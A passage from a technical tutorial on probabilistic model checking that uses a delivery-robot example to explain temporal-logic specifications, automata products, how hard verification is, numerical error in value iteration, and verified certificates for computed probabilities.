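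The alternative is to keep two numbers and put a limit on one of them. If the operator asks for the lowest crash probability among strategies that deliver with probability at least 0.9, the answer is 0.036, slightly less than 1/26. The robot achieves this by deciding at the start, with probability 0.064, to wait forever, and otherwise going slow, which makes its delivery probability exactly 0.9. If the operator meant 0.9 as a safety margin and not as permission to skip deliveries, the requirement is too weak. Requiring the highest achievable delivery probability, 25/26, brings the lowest crash probability back to 1/26.

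### Extra solutions from the waiting loop

The junction, together with the action wait, is an end component: the robot can stay there forever. End components cause trouble when a model checker looks for a maximum. With waiting allowed, the equations for the highest crash probability are:

- x(j) = max(0.1, 0.02 + 0.48 · x(b), x(j))
- x(b) = max(x(j), 0.3)

The correct solution is still x(j) = 0.164 and x(b) = 0.3. But setting both to 0.5 also satisfies the equations, since the first becomes 0.5 = max(0.1, 0.26, 0.5). x(j) can be any number from 0.164 to 1, because the option of waiting always has the same value as the junction, so the equations can hold even when that value is too high.

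Fixing the value-0 states does not remove the loop from the equations here, because the robot can crash from the junction under some strategies, so the search for the maximum leaves the junction undecided. Chatterjee and colleagues show that fixing those states is enough for a minimum or for a given strategy, but not for a maximum. Under a given memoryless strategy, either the robot always waits at the junction and the graph search sets the junction's value to 0, or it sometimes leaves and the equation has one solution.

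Model checkers can find the maximum by taking the smallest solution of the equations. They can also collapse each end component into a single state before solving, which Hartmanns and colleagues list among the standard preparations. For the robot, this removes the waiting loop and leaves the maximum unchanged.

The loop can also cause errors in policy iteration. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which a system can try to complete a task or wait, possibly forever. Starting from a strategy that waits, policy iteration raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Waiting then appears to be as good as acting, because it leads to a state with value 1. If policy iteration switched actions on a tie, it could return to waiting and to a probability of 0, so it switches only when the new action is strictly better.

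### Winning a game or collecting cherries

A strategy that is best for one goal can also do much worse than the best possible on another. In the First Orchard board game, a player following the strategy that Volk and colleagues computed for winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 under a strategy optimised for cherries.

A smaller version of the game, with two apples and two cherries, shows why the goals conflict. Its die has four equally likely results: apple, cherry, basket (take either fruit) and raven. Suppose two apples and one cherry are left, and the raven is two steps from the orchard. Taking an apple leaves one fruit of each kind, from where the players win with probability 19/24. Taking the cherry leaves two apples and a probability of 20/27. If the raven moves, the probability is 13/36. The Bellman equation for this state is

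¼ · (19/24 + 20/27 + max(19/24, 20/27) + 13/36) = 145/216 ≈ 0.671

where the maximum is for the basket. Players who want to win take an apple, because with fruit on both trees fewer rolls are wasted. Players who only want cherries take the last cherry and have reached their goal. In the full game, Volk and colleagues found that a simple rule describes good play: take the kind of fruit with the most pieces left.

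That rule doesn't determine which fruit to take when two trees have the same number left, and the choice affects the probability of collecting all the cherries. Suppose that in the small game one apple and one cherry are left, the raven is two steps away, and the players are about to roll. Their chance of winning is 19/24, whichever fruit they would take at a basket. From there, they collect all the cherries with probability 8/9 ≈ 0.889 if they choose the cherry at every such tie, compared with 121/144 ≈ 0.840 if they choose the apple. The full game starts with all four trees level, and Volk and colleagues remark that Storm's strategies contain arbitrary choices. So 0.773 applies to the strategy that Storm happened to return, and other strategies that win just as often would give different probabilities. An engineer could find their range by deleting every action that lowers the chance of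 winning, then computing the minimum and maximum cherry probability over the remaining choices.

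## Probabilities of temporal-logic properties

A reachability probability concerns only whether a run enters certain states. Many requirements also concern order or repetition. For example, the robot should deliver after at most one obstacle, or it should keep delivering forever. To compute the probability that a run meets such a requirement, a model checker combines the Markov chain with a small automaton that tracks the run's progress. This produces a larger chain, where the model checker can compute the answer as a reachability probability.

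### What an LTL formula means

An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, give the standard definition. Write π for a run and π[i:] for the part of it that starts at position i, counting from 0. Then:

- a label is true of π if the first state of π carries it
- "not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings
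- X φ is true of π if φ is true of π[1:]
- φ U ψ is true of π if ψ is true of π[i:] for some i, and φ is true of π[k:] for every k < i

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", and G φ stands for "not F not φ". Nesting them gives useful patterns. G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, F G φ means that φ holds at every position from some point on, and G (φ => F ψ) means that whenever φ holds, ψ holds at the same position or a later one.

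The requirement that the robot delivers after at most one obstacle looks like this:

```
!"blocked" U ("delivered" | ("blocked" & X (!"blocked" U "delivered")))
```

The robot eventually delivers, and it meets at most one obstacle before it does.

### Adding a probability bound

A chain produces many runs, so a requirement on the robot needs a probability as well as a formula. The expression P≥0.9 [φ] is true of a state if a run starting there satisfies φ with probability at least 0.9. If φ can be any LTL formula, the logic is probabilistic LTL. PCTL allows only one temporal operator in the brackets, applied to statements about states, so a second temporal operator nested inside the first needs its own probability bound.

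The difference affects the numbers. Consider a robot that always goes slow and back, and the event that it meets an obstacle and later delivers. In LTL this is F ("blocked" & F "delivered"), and its probability is 0.48 × 25/26 ≈ 0.462. The nearest PCTL version is

```
P=? [ F ("blocked" & P>=0.9 [ F "delivered" ]) ]
```

which asks how likely the robot is to reach a blocked state from which delivery has probability at least 0.9. The blocked state b qualifies, because the robot delivers from there with probability 25/26 ≈ 0.962, so the answer is 0.48. If the inner bound is 0.97, b no longer qualifies and the answer drops to 0.

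Checking a PCTL formula takes little computation because a program can work from the inside out. It computes the inner probability for every state, labels the states that meet the bound, and treats the new label like any other. Each operator requires one calculation of the kind described in the previous section. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that when bounds are nested on an MDP, the usual semantics lets each P operator refer to a different strategy, whereas a real robot has only one. Fixing the strategy removes this problem because every operator then refers to the same one.

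### Running an automaton alongside the chain

An LTL formula with nested operators has no such shortcut, because whether the second obstacle matters depends on whether there was a first. The model checker therefore translates the formula into an automaton that reads the labels of the states as the run enters them. For at most one obstacle, four automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | on "blocked" | on "delivered" | on anything else |
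|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no obstacle so far) | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 (one obstacle so far) | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no |

The automaton also needs an acceptance condition, which picks out the runs that satisfy the formula. The simplest kind, a Büchi condition, accepts a run if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. Here the only marked state is "yes". If the robot crashes, the automaton stays in state 0 or 1 forever, so it does not accept the run.

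The next step is to build the product, a chain whose states are pairs of a robot state and an automaton state. Hahn, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation*, define its transitions. The product moves from (s, q) to (t, r) with the chain's own probability of moving from s to t, provided that r is the automaton's next state after q when it reads the label of t. All other moves have probability 0. The construction resembles the one for a strategy with memory, except that this memory only observes and never influences an action. For the robot that always goes slow and back, the part that matters is:

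| Pair | Next pair and its probability |
|---|---|
| (j, 0) | (d, yes) 0.50, (b, 1) 0.48, (c, 0) 0.02 |
| (b, 1) | (j, 1) 1 |
| (j, 1) | (d, yes) 0.50, (b, no) 0.48, (c, 1) 0.02 |

The program then finds the product's bottom strongly connected components. These are sets of states that can all reach one another and that a run can't leave. In a finite chain, a run enters one of them with probability 1 and then visits every state in it infinitely often. The acceptance condition depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often, so almost all runs that enter an accepting component satisfy the formula, and almost none of the others do. In the robot's product, each bottom component is a single pair in which the robot has delivered or crashed, and only (d, yes) is accepting.

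We can now calculate the probability of reaching (d, yes). From (j, 1) it is 0.50, because a second obstacle leads to "no". From (j, 0) it is 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.74. For the robot that tosses a coin each time it visits the junction, the same calculation gives 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.868.

The careful robot, which always goes slow and back, does worse here. Its value of 0.74 is the lowest that any strategy in the original table can produce, although its crash probability is also the lowest. The highest value is 0.932, for the robot that goes slow first and fast after an obstacle.

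### Deliveries without end

Suppose again that the robot returns to the junction after every delivery, and that the operator wants it to deliver infinitely often, written as G F "delivered". The automaton for this property needs only two states. One records that the robot has just delivered, and the automaton accepts if it visits that state infinitely often.

A crash is then eventually certain under the always-slow strategy, so the crashed state is the only bottom component. No deliveries happen there, so the probability of infinitely many deliveries is 0. It is also 0 for the robot that always goes fast, and it would be 0 for a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing on each delivery.

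The robots' crash probabilities differ when the number of deliveries is limited, as the earlier figures for ten deliveries showed. With a limit of 100, the robot that always goes slow crashes with probability 1 − (25/26)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98. It makes 25 deliveries on average before it crashes, while the fast robot makes 9. To keep the risk of a crash over 100 deliveries below 0.05, a robot would need a crash probability of about 0.0005 per delivery, 75 times lower than the slow robot's. Whoever makes the safety claim decides how many deliveries the requirement should cover.

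Writing "100 deliveries" in LTL would take a very long formula. It is easier to put a counter in the model:

```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 = j, 1 = b, 2 = d, 3 = c
  n : [0..100] init 0;  // completed deliveries

  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.48:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [back] s=1 -> (s'=0);
  [next] s=2 -> (s'=0) & (n'=min(n+1,100));
  [stay] s=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "crashed" = s=3;
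```

The query `P=? [ F ("crashed" & n<100) ]` then returns 0.98.

If someone always carries a crashed robot back to the junction, the probability that it delivers infinitely often rises from 0 to 1, because all four states then form one bottom component. The robot also crashes infinitely often with probability 1. Both results hold for the careful robot and the reckless one, because these properties don't measure how frequently the robot delivers or crashes. An engineer who cares about the rate needs a long-run average instead.

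### Why the automaton must not guess

The automaton in the example is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the next label determine its next state. Nondeterministic automata are easier to construct from a formula and often far smaller. They accept a run if at least one way of resolving their choices succeeds, so a choice can in effect be a guess about later labels, which the automaton checks as it reads them.

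An automaton that guesses can produce wrong probabilities when it is combined with a probabilistic model. For example, an automaton might first guess whether the robot will deliver on its next step and accept if the guess is right. One of the two guesses is right for every run, so the automaton accepts every run and the correct probability is 1. But if the program treats the guess as a choice of action in the product, the guess is made before the outcome is known. Under the "Always slow" strategy, the robot delivers on the first step with probability 0.5, so either guess is right half the time and the program reports 0.5.

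On a chain, the program can instead add the probabilities of the two guesses, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. *Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (Baier, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) proves that adding works whenever the automaton is unambiguous, meaning that no run has more than one successful sequence of guesses. Otherwise, the sum counts some runs more than once. The rows of the product no longer have to sum to 1, so its bottom components no longer identify the right equations, and the paper develops a different analysis. The resulting algorithm still takes polynomial time in the size of the chain and the automaton.

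An unambiguous automaton can be much smaller than a deterministic one. Suppose the robot has a warning light, and the property is that the light was on exactly ten steps before the first crash. An unambiguous automaton guesses which step comes ten before the crash and counts from there, which takes 11 states. A deterministic automaton has to store the light's last ten values, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In the worst case, translating an LTL formula into an unambiguous automaton is exponential in the formula's length, while translating it into a deterministic one is doubly exponential.

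Determinism also limits what an automaton with a Büchi condition can express. No such deterministic automaton can express F G !"blocked", the property that the robot eventually stops meeting obstacles. If one existed, we could feed it obstacle-free steps until it visited a marked state, then one obstacle, and repeat this forever. It would accept the resulting run, which has infinitely many obstacles. Deterministic automata therefore need a richer condition, usually a Rabin condition, which is a list of pairs of sets of states (A, R). The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits A infinitely often and R only finitely often. For F G !"blocked", one pair is enough, where R contains the state entered after an obstacle and A contains the state entered after an obstacle-free step.

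### When the strategy is still open

In an MDP, the strategy determines which states a run ends up repeating, so the program looks for end components of the product instead of bottom components. An end component is a set of states and actions in which some strategy can keep the run forever while visiting every state. Under any strategy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability 1. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the program builds the product, finds the accepting end components, and computes the maximum probability of reaching any of them. To get a minimum, the program computes the maximum for the negated formula and subtracts it from 1.

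When the robot may wait at the junction, the junction and the action wait form an accepting end component for the property G !"crashed", so the maximum probability is 1. But under the strategy always slow, the junction belongs to no bottom component, because every run eventually leaves it permanently.

Adding up guesses does not work here, since their probabilities depend on the strategy. An automaton that guesses early on and is deterministic afterwards can work. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such limit-deterministic automata, which are deterministic after they pass an accepting transition. For F G !"blocked", the automaton guesses once that the robot has passed the last obstacle. It can delay this guess until the run has settled into an end component without obstacles, so it never has to predict a random event. The automaton that guessed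 the next delivery is also limit-deterministic, but it fails, so an automaton must also be able to delay its guesses.

### How hard the computation is

*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) shows that computing the exact probability of an LTL formula on a fixed chain takes worst-case time exponential in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the chain. Deciding whether the probability is 1 is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking LTL is already PSPACE-hard for systems with no probabilities, as *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) notes, so the difficulty does not come from chance.

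For an MDP, deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1 under every strategy takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula and quadratic in the size of the model. The problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

Their algorithm for chains shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It removes the temporal operators one by one, starting with the innermost, without using an automaton. In the formula for at most one obstacle, the innermost part is !"blocked" U "delivered", which holds from the junction with probability 0.5 under always slow. The algorithm splits the junction into two copies, one for visits after which this part holds and one for visits after which it does not, so a label on the copies can replace the operator. The robot enters each copy with probability 0.5 when it arrives at the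 junction. From the first copy it always delivers. From the second it meets an obstacle with probability 0.48/0.5 = 0.96 and crashes with probability 0.04. Half of the runs start in the first copy and satisfy the whole formula. A run also satisfies it by starting in the second copy, meeting an obstacle and returning to the first copy, which has probability 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.24. The total is again 0.74.

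Each removal at most doubles the number of states, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of removals. The split at the junction requires knowing the probability 0.5, and in an MDP that probability changes with the strategy.

These bounds matter less than they seem to because, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark, programs tend to be large and specifications short. Still, building the automata used to be a practical obstacle. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* describes a test from about ten years earlier in which PRISM translated one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states. Two such requirements joined by "and" produced an automaton with over ten thousand states, and the translation of three did not finish within a week. Hahn and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with approximate automata, which take less computation to build,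 and refining them only for the components where the approximation didn't settle the answer. Newer translators build much smaller automata directly. PRISM can call them as external programs, and Storm uses one of them, the Spot library.

### Writing down the wrong requirement

A model checker computes the probability of the formula it receives, but people often write formulas that don't mean what they intended. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2023) surveyed people's understanding of LTL and found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners.

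The word "until" is easy to misread. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) ask whether "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true. In LTL it doesn't, so their example "no cookie until the homework is done" allows a child who finishes the homework and still eats no cookie. For the robot, !"blocked" U "delivered" has probability 0.5 under the always slow strategy. If "until" did require x to become false, the robot would have to be blocked at the moment of delivery, and the probability would be 0.

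"Until" also requires its second part to happen. A robot that waits at the junction forever satisfies !"crashed" U "delivered" with probability 0, since it never delivers. Under the "weak until" operator W, which drops this requirement, the probability is 1. Ohlmann and colleagues build their safety formulas from W because any violation of a safety requirement shows up after finitely many steps, and a robot that only waits never commits such a violation.

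A missing G is harder to notice, because `"blocked" => F "delivered"` can be read as requiring the robot to deliver after any obstacle. Without G, the formula applies only to the first state of the run. That state is the junction, where the robot is not blocked, so the formula is true of every robot, including one that always crashes. With G in front, its probability under always slow is 1 − 0.48/26 ≈ 0.98. A run that crashes without meeting an obstacle still satisfies the formula.

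Testing a formula on one model may not reveal the error. In the robot's original table, delivering after at most one obstacle is the same event as delivering within three steps, so both formulas give 0.74 under the always-slow strategy. The formulas give different probabilities only for a robot that sometimes waits. For the hesitant robot, the first formula still gives 0.74, but the second gives 0.138.

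Rules that are reasonable individually are sometimes impossible to follow together. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks, which tell drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and never to cross a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line, a self-driving car can't pass it without breaking one of the rules, unless the lane is unusually wide. Model checking can expose such a conflict before anyone builds the car, by showing that the maximum probability of obeying both rules and reaching the destination is 0.

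### Deriving formulas from text and examples

Language models can now do some of the translation from English. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They collected five formulas from each model for each requirement, 450 in all, and judged the meaning of each by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models perform well enough to be useful in practice without special training. They also describe an earlier system for a related logic that reached 46.4% accuracy after training on the task, compared with 2% for a prompted model.

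It is also difficult to judge whether a generated formula is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) mainly measures whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. This accepts a correct formula in any form but assumes that the reference is correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements for which the generated formula differs from the expected one. In such cases the generated formula may express a different but reasonable reading of the requirement. For this reason, Newcomb and Ochoa treated their own formulas as guides. They also had each model match each phrase of the requirement to part of the formula, so that someone who doesn't read LTL can object to the translation.

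PriTL, a tool by Roy and colleagues, derives formulas from behaviour instead of text. It takes Markov chains produced by good and bad strategies and searches for the shortest formula with a probability bound that is true of all the good chains and none of the bad ones. It tries formulas from shortest to longest, using PRISM to compute each formula's probability in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, the tool sets the bound halfway between them.

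In one experiment, an agent on a slippery frozen lake had to reach a campsite. The good strategies came from training on the task "reach the campsite and never fall into a hole", and the bad ones came from training on "reach the campsite" alone. In under two seconds, PriTL returned P>0.76 [G !hole], which captures the clause missing from the second task. This is an impressive way to discover what a trained agent's instructions left out.

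It is less reliable as a way of obtaining the requirement itself. The tool compared good strategies with mediocre ones for the task of visiting campsite a and then campsite b. It returned a formula that both campsites are likely to be visited, in any order, which was enough to tell the strategies apart. The bound of 0.76 also depends on which strategies were in the sample, and does not show how many falls anyone would tolerate.

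For a starker case, suppose the delivery robot's always-slow strategy is the only good example and its always-fast strategy is the only bad one. The probability of never crashing is 0.962 for always slow and 0.9 for always fast, a gap of about 0.06. The probability of meeting an obstacle is 0.48 for always slow and 0 for always fast, a gap of 0.48. Among the shortest formulas, PriTL selects the one with the widest gap, so the robot's specification would include P>0.24 [F "blocked"], which requires the robot to meet an obstacle with probability above 0.24.

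## Numerical error and certificates for the computed probability

Value iteration, the default method in PRISM and Storm, approaches the answer step by step and stops when the values hardly change between steps. It can stop too early, because the values can change very slowly while still far from the answer.

### A small change and a large error

Suppose that in each second a machine breaks down ("bad") with probability 10⁻⁷, its owner retires it in working order ("good") with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise it keeps running. The two endings are equally likely, so the machine eventually breaks down with probability 0.5, which is also the solution of the equation x = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)x.

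Value iteration starts with x = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. The first step gives 10⁻⁷, so a program that stops when the value changes by less than 10⁻⁶ stops there and reports 10⁻⁷ as the probability. If it instead stops when the change is less than 10⁻⁶ times the value, it runs for about 912,000 steps and reports 0.083, a sixth of the true probability.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that most model checkers use a default threshold of 10⁻⁶, and that this threshold has no formal relation to the error in the result. For this machine, the remaining error is about five million times the last change, because the machine runs for five million seconds on average. If each step of the model were one day, the absolute test would stop at about 0.4999.

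The values start at 0 and only rise, so value iteration always underestimates the probability. For a crash probability, this makes the system look safer than it is. Hartmanns (2021) reports in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that model checkers used these stopping rules for roughly a decade before Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the rules do not bound the error.

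### Bounds from below and above

**Interval iteration** runs value iteration twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two results, and the program stops when they are close enough. After 912,000 steps the machine's bounds are 0.083 and 0.917, so the user can see that the result is not yet useful. The bounds come within 10⁻⁶ of each other after about 69 million steps.

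The method needs twice the memory and twice the work per step. The program must also prepare the model by setting the value-0 states to 0 and, for a maximum, collapsing the end components. Otherwise the upper bound for a robot that has already delivered would stay at 1 forever. After this preparation the bounds are certain to meet. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prove a limit on the number of steps, but it is usually far higher than necessary. For the delivery robot that always goes slow and back, the limit is about 69,000 steps, while 37 are enough.

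**Sound value iteration**, described in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), calculates the probability of reaching the target within k steps and also the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, meaning that it has not reached the target but still can. For the machine, these are 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 2·10⁻⁷ after one step. An undecided machine is back where it started, so its probability x of reaching the target satisfies x = 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 2·10⁻⁷)x, which immediately gives x = 10⁻⁷ / (2·10⁻⁷) = 0.5. In a chain with several undecided states, the same division gives a different number for each state, and the true probabilities lie between the smallest and largest of these numbers. The guarantee and the preparation are the same as for interval iteration. The machine is an ideal case because it has only one undecided state, and the method can still be very slow on harder models.

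**Optimistic value iteration**, which Hartmanns and Kaminski introduced, relies on ordinary value iteration usually getting close to the answer, though without a proof that it has. The program runs value iteration until it would normally stop, adds a small margin to every value to guess an upper bound, and applies one more step to these guesses. If no value rises, the guesses are upper bounds. If they turn out to be too low, the program tightens its threshold and continues.

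In Hartmanns and Kaminski's worked example, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.05. Value iteration stops at 0.42. The first guess at an upper bound, 0.47, rises to 0.476, so the program rejects it. Value iteration then continues to 0.474, and the next guess, 0.524, falls to 0.519. The program accepts this guess, which establishes that the answer lies between 0.479 and 0.519.

This method needs less preparation, but nothing guarantees that it will finish, although it did on every model that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried. It usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. It does not help with the machine, where a guess passes only if it is at least 0.5. With a margin of one millionth of the value, reaching such a guess again takes about 69 million steps.

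### Exact arithmetic and measured results

A program can return the exact probability by calculating with fractions, but the fractions can become very long. For the robot that always goes slow and back, seven steps of value iteration give 28453/781250, although the answer is 1/26. Exact methods therefore avoid long iterations. Policy iteration can solve each strategy's equations by elimination. Rational search looks for a simple fraction near an approximate result and checks whether it solves the equations.

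Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods on 80 benchmark problems with a time limit of 15 minutes. They counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value. These are the results for Storm:

| Method | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 |
| interval iteration | 77 | 0 |
| optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 |
| linear programming (Gurobi solver) | 47 | 1 |
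| policy iteration with exact arithmetic | at least 50 | 0 |
| rational search | 25 | 0 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method, but it gave five wrong answers in 80, which is a lot for a tool meant to give guarantees. None of the methods with guarantees was clearly best, and changing the tool affected the running time about as much as changing the method. In a third model checker, mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong results, interval iteration 12 and sound value iteration 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components.

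Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their usual implementations aren't. Hartmanns and colleagues built a game in which a player walks from the middle of a line towards a win at one end or a loss at the other. Each step sends the player back to the start with probability ½, and at any point the player can instead jump to an even chance of winning or losing. The lowest and highest probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. With 20 steps to each end, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. Policy iteration failed on anything longer than that, and each of the nine linear programming solvers failed beyond some length between 18 and 34, typically returning about ½ for both probabilities. Stricter tolerances only moved the point of failure. Storm's exact mode gave the right answers.

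A small numerical error can prevent policy iteration from switching to a better action. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.1. The other leads to a second state, from which the process usually returns to the start but occasionally ends, with an even chance of success, so always choosing this action succeeds with probability 0.5. If the program starts with the first action, trying the second once looks only slightly better, because the process usually returns to the start, where the current value is 0.1. An error in that value can be larger than the difference between the actions, and the program then keeps the first action and reports about 0.1 instead of the correct maximum of 0.5.

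A fixed strategy leaves no actions to compare, so this failure can't occur. But value iteration can still return a wrong probability, as it did for the machine, which also has no choices.

### Rounding

The guarantees given so far for interval, sound and optimistic value iteration assume that the computer makes no rounding errors. Model checkers normally use 64-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Just storing the machine's model in 32-bit numbers would cause a visible error. The closest 32-bit number to 1 − 2·10⁻⁷ is about 1 − 1.79·10⁻⁷, and with this number the equation's solution is 0.56. With 64-bit numbers, the error in the solution from storing the model is smaller than 10⁻⁹.

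Hartmanns shows that 64 bits can still be too few. In a small chain whose true probability is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸, it is false that the probability is at most ½. But the nearest 64-bit number to the true probability is exactly ½, so rounding removes the difference. Storm reported the property as true even with its option for sound algorithms, and gave the right answer only with exact arithmetic. A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ wouldn't matter to an operator, but rounding errors can add up over many steps, and a user can't tell from the output whether they have.

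The remedy is directed rounding. An interval iteration program can set the processor to round every result down when computing lower bounds and up when computing upper bounds, so the true probability stays between them. On the chain above, all of Hartmanns's programs with directed rounding returned "unknown", which is correct given their precision.

With directed rounding, the bounds may stop moving before they are close enough. The machine's bounds would stop roughly 10⁻⁹ apart, which is harmless, but the problem can be more serious in other models. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration with ordinary rounding until the values stopped changing, and in 9 of 44 cases the error still exceeded the competition's limit. Hartmanns expects directed rounding to stop progress too early more often, because it pushes the bounds away from the answer.

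How much switching the rounding direction slows the computation depends on the processor and the code. Switching for every state roughly doubled the running time on one Intel laptop, and the slowdown was far worse with a standard library function under Windows. Updating all the lower bounds first and then all the upper bounds removed almost all of the slowdown from switching. On newer processors, each instruction can specify its own rounding direction, and there was almost no slowdown.

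### Checking an upper bound in one step

The wrong results in mcsta show that a correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. To address this, a model checker can return a certificate along with its result. A simple independent program can use this data to confirm the result without repeating the whole computation.

The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues use the same test as optimistic value iteration. Suppose a model checker reports that the robot that always goes slow and back crashes with probability at most 0.04. Its certificate gives the value 0.04 to the junction j and the blocked path b, 1 to the crash state c, and 0 to the delivered state d. The checking program applies one Bellman update:

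- at j: 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.04 = 0.0392, which is below 0.04
- at b: 0.04, which is unchanged
- at c and d: 1 and 0, which are unchanged

No value has risen, so the crash probability is at most 0.04, and the robot meets its operator's limit of 0.05.

One update is enough because value iteration started from 0 can never rise above the certificate. Its starting values are no larger than the certificate's, and larger inputs to an update never produce smaller outputs. After one step, its values are therefore no larger than the updated certificate's, which are no larger than the original certificate's. The same argument applies to every later step. Value iteration approaches the true probability, so the true probability can't exceed the certificate either, regardless of how the model checker found the number 0.04.

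Some correct bounds fail the test because it checks each state's value against the values of its successors. If the certificate gave 0.04 to j and 0.05 to b, both numbers would be true upper bounds, but the update at j would raise its value to 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.044.

A certificate can also cover every strategy if the update takes the maximum over the available actions. The values 0.164 at j and 0.3 at b pass this test, which proves that no strategy crashes from j with probability above 0.164. They still pass if the robot can wait at the junction, because waiting gives 0.164 again.

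### Why lower bounds need more

A lower bound is useful for proving that a robot breaks a limit, or that it delivers often enough. Reversing the test, so that values pass if none of them falls, does not establish a lower bound. Setting every state's value to 1 satisfies the equations, as mentioned earlier, so the reversed test would accept the claim that the robot always crashes.

Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such false solutions with a ranking function, which gives each state a number of steps to the target, or infinity. The target has rank 0, and the rank of any other state must be at least one more than the lowest rank among its next states. A state may have a positive lower bound only if its rank is finite.

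For the robot, c has rank 0, j has rank 1 because it can lead directly to c, and b has rank 2. The only next state of d is d itself, so its rank would have to be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number. So d has rank infinity, and its lower bound must be 0. With this correction, 0.038 at j and b passes the reversed test, since 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.038 = 0.03824, which is above 0.038. Together, the two certificates prove that the crash probability is between 0.038 and 0.04.

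A lower bound on a maximum also needs a strategy that achieves the bound. Chatterjee and colleagues either include the strategy in the certificate or compute the ranks using only actions that support the claimed values. If the robot may wait, either method excludes the false solution of 0.5 at both j and b. Waiting is the only action that supports 0.5 at the junction, and it keeps the robot there, so the junction gets rank infinity and the checker rejects the claim.

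### A verified checker

The checker could itself contain errors, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that any bound with a valid certificate is correct. They then used Isabelle to generate an executable checker that calculates with exact fractions.

A small rounding error can make a certificate fail an exact check. The robot's crash probability is 1/26 = 0.03846153…. If a model checker rounds this down to 0.0384615, the update gives the larger value 0.03846152, so the upper bound fails. If it rounds up to 0.0384616, the bound passes. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason. Directed rounding helped, and so did replacing each value with a weighted average of its old and updated values, which slows the iteration but keeps the values moving in one direction.

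Chatterjee and colleagues tested certificates on 447 benchmark problems, requiring upper and lower bounds within a relative difference of 10⁻⁶. Exact policy iteration or the improved interval iteration produced valid certificates for 396 of them. Producing a certificate usually took no more than twice as long as exact policy iteration alone, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. Running the verified checker then roughly doubled the total time for exact policy iteration. The checker handled models with about 100,000 states in a few seconds and models with a million states usually within 30 seconds, much of it spent reading the files. Above ten million states, producing the certificate usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The extra time seems modest for a safety claim, especially as the certificates also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development.

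Kohlen and colleagues verified the model checker's algorithm instead of checking each result. They proved in Isabelle that interval iteration is correct and derived fast low-level code from the verified algorithm, including the directed rounding. The code is built into mcsta and is competitive with existing tools. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the reported bounds, but not that the bounds are close together, because rounding may prevent them from ever getting close. As a reason for such proofs, they cite an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration that affects only one of 78 models in a standard benchmark set.

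A certificate also applies only to the table of states and probabilities that the checker receives. Storm builds this table from a file in PRISM's language, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify that step. If Storm misread the robot's file and entered 0.002 instead of 0.02 for a crash on the slow route, the checker would accept a certificate based on the wrong crash probability.

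## Checking strategies learned by reinforcement learning

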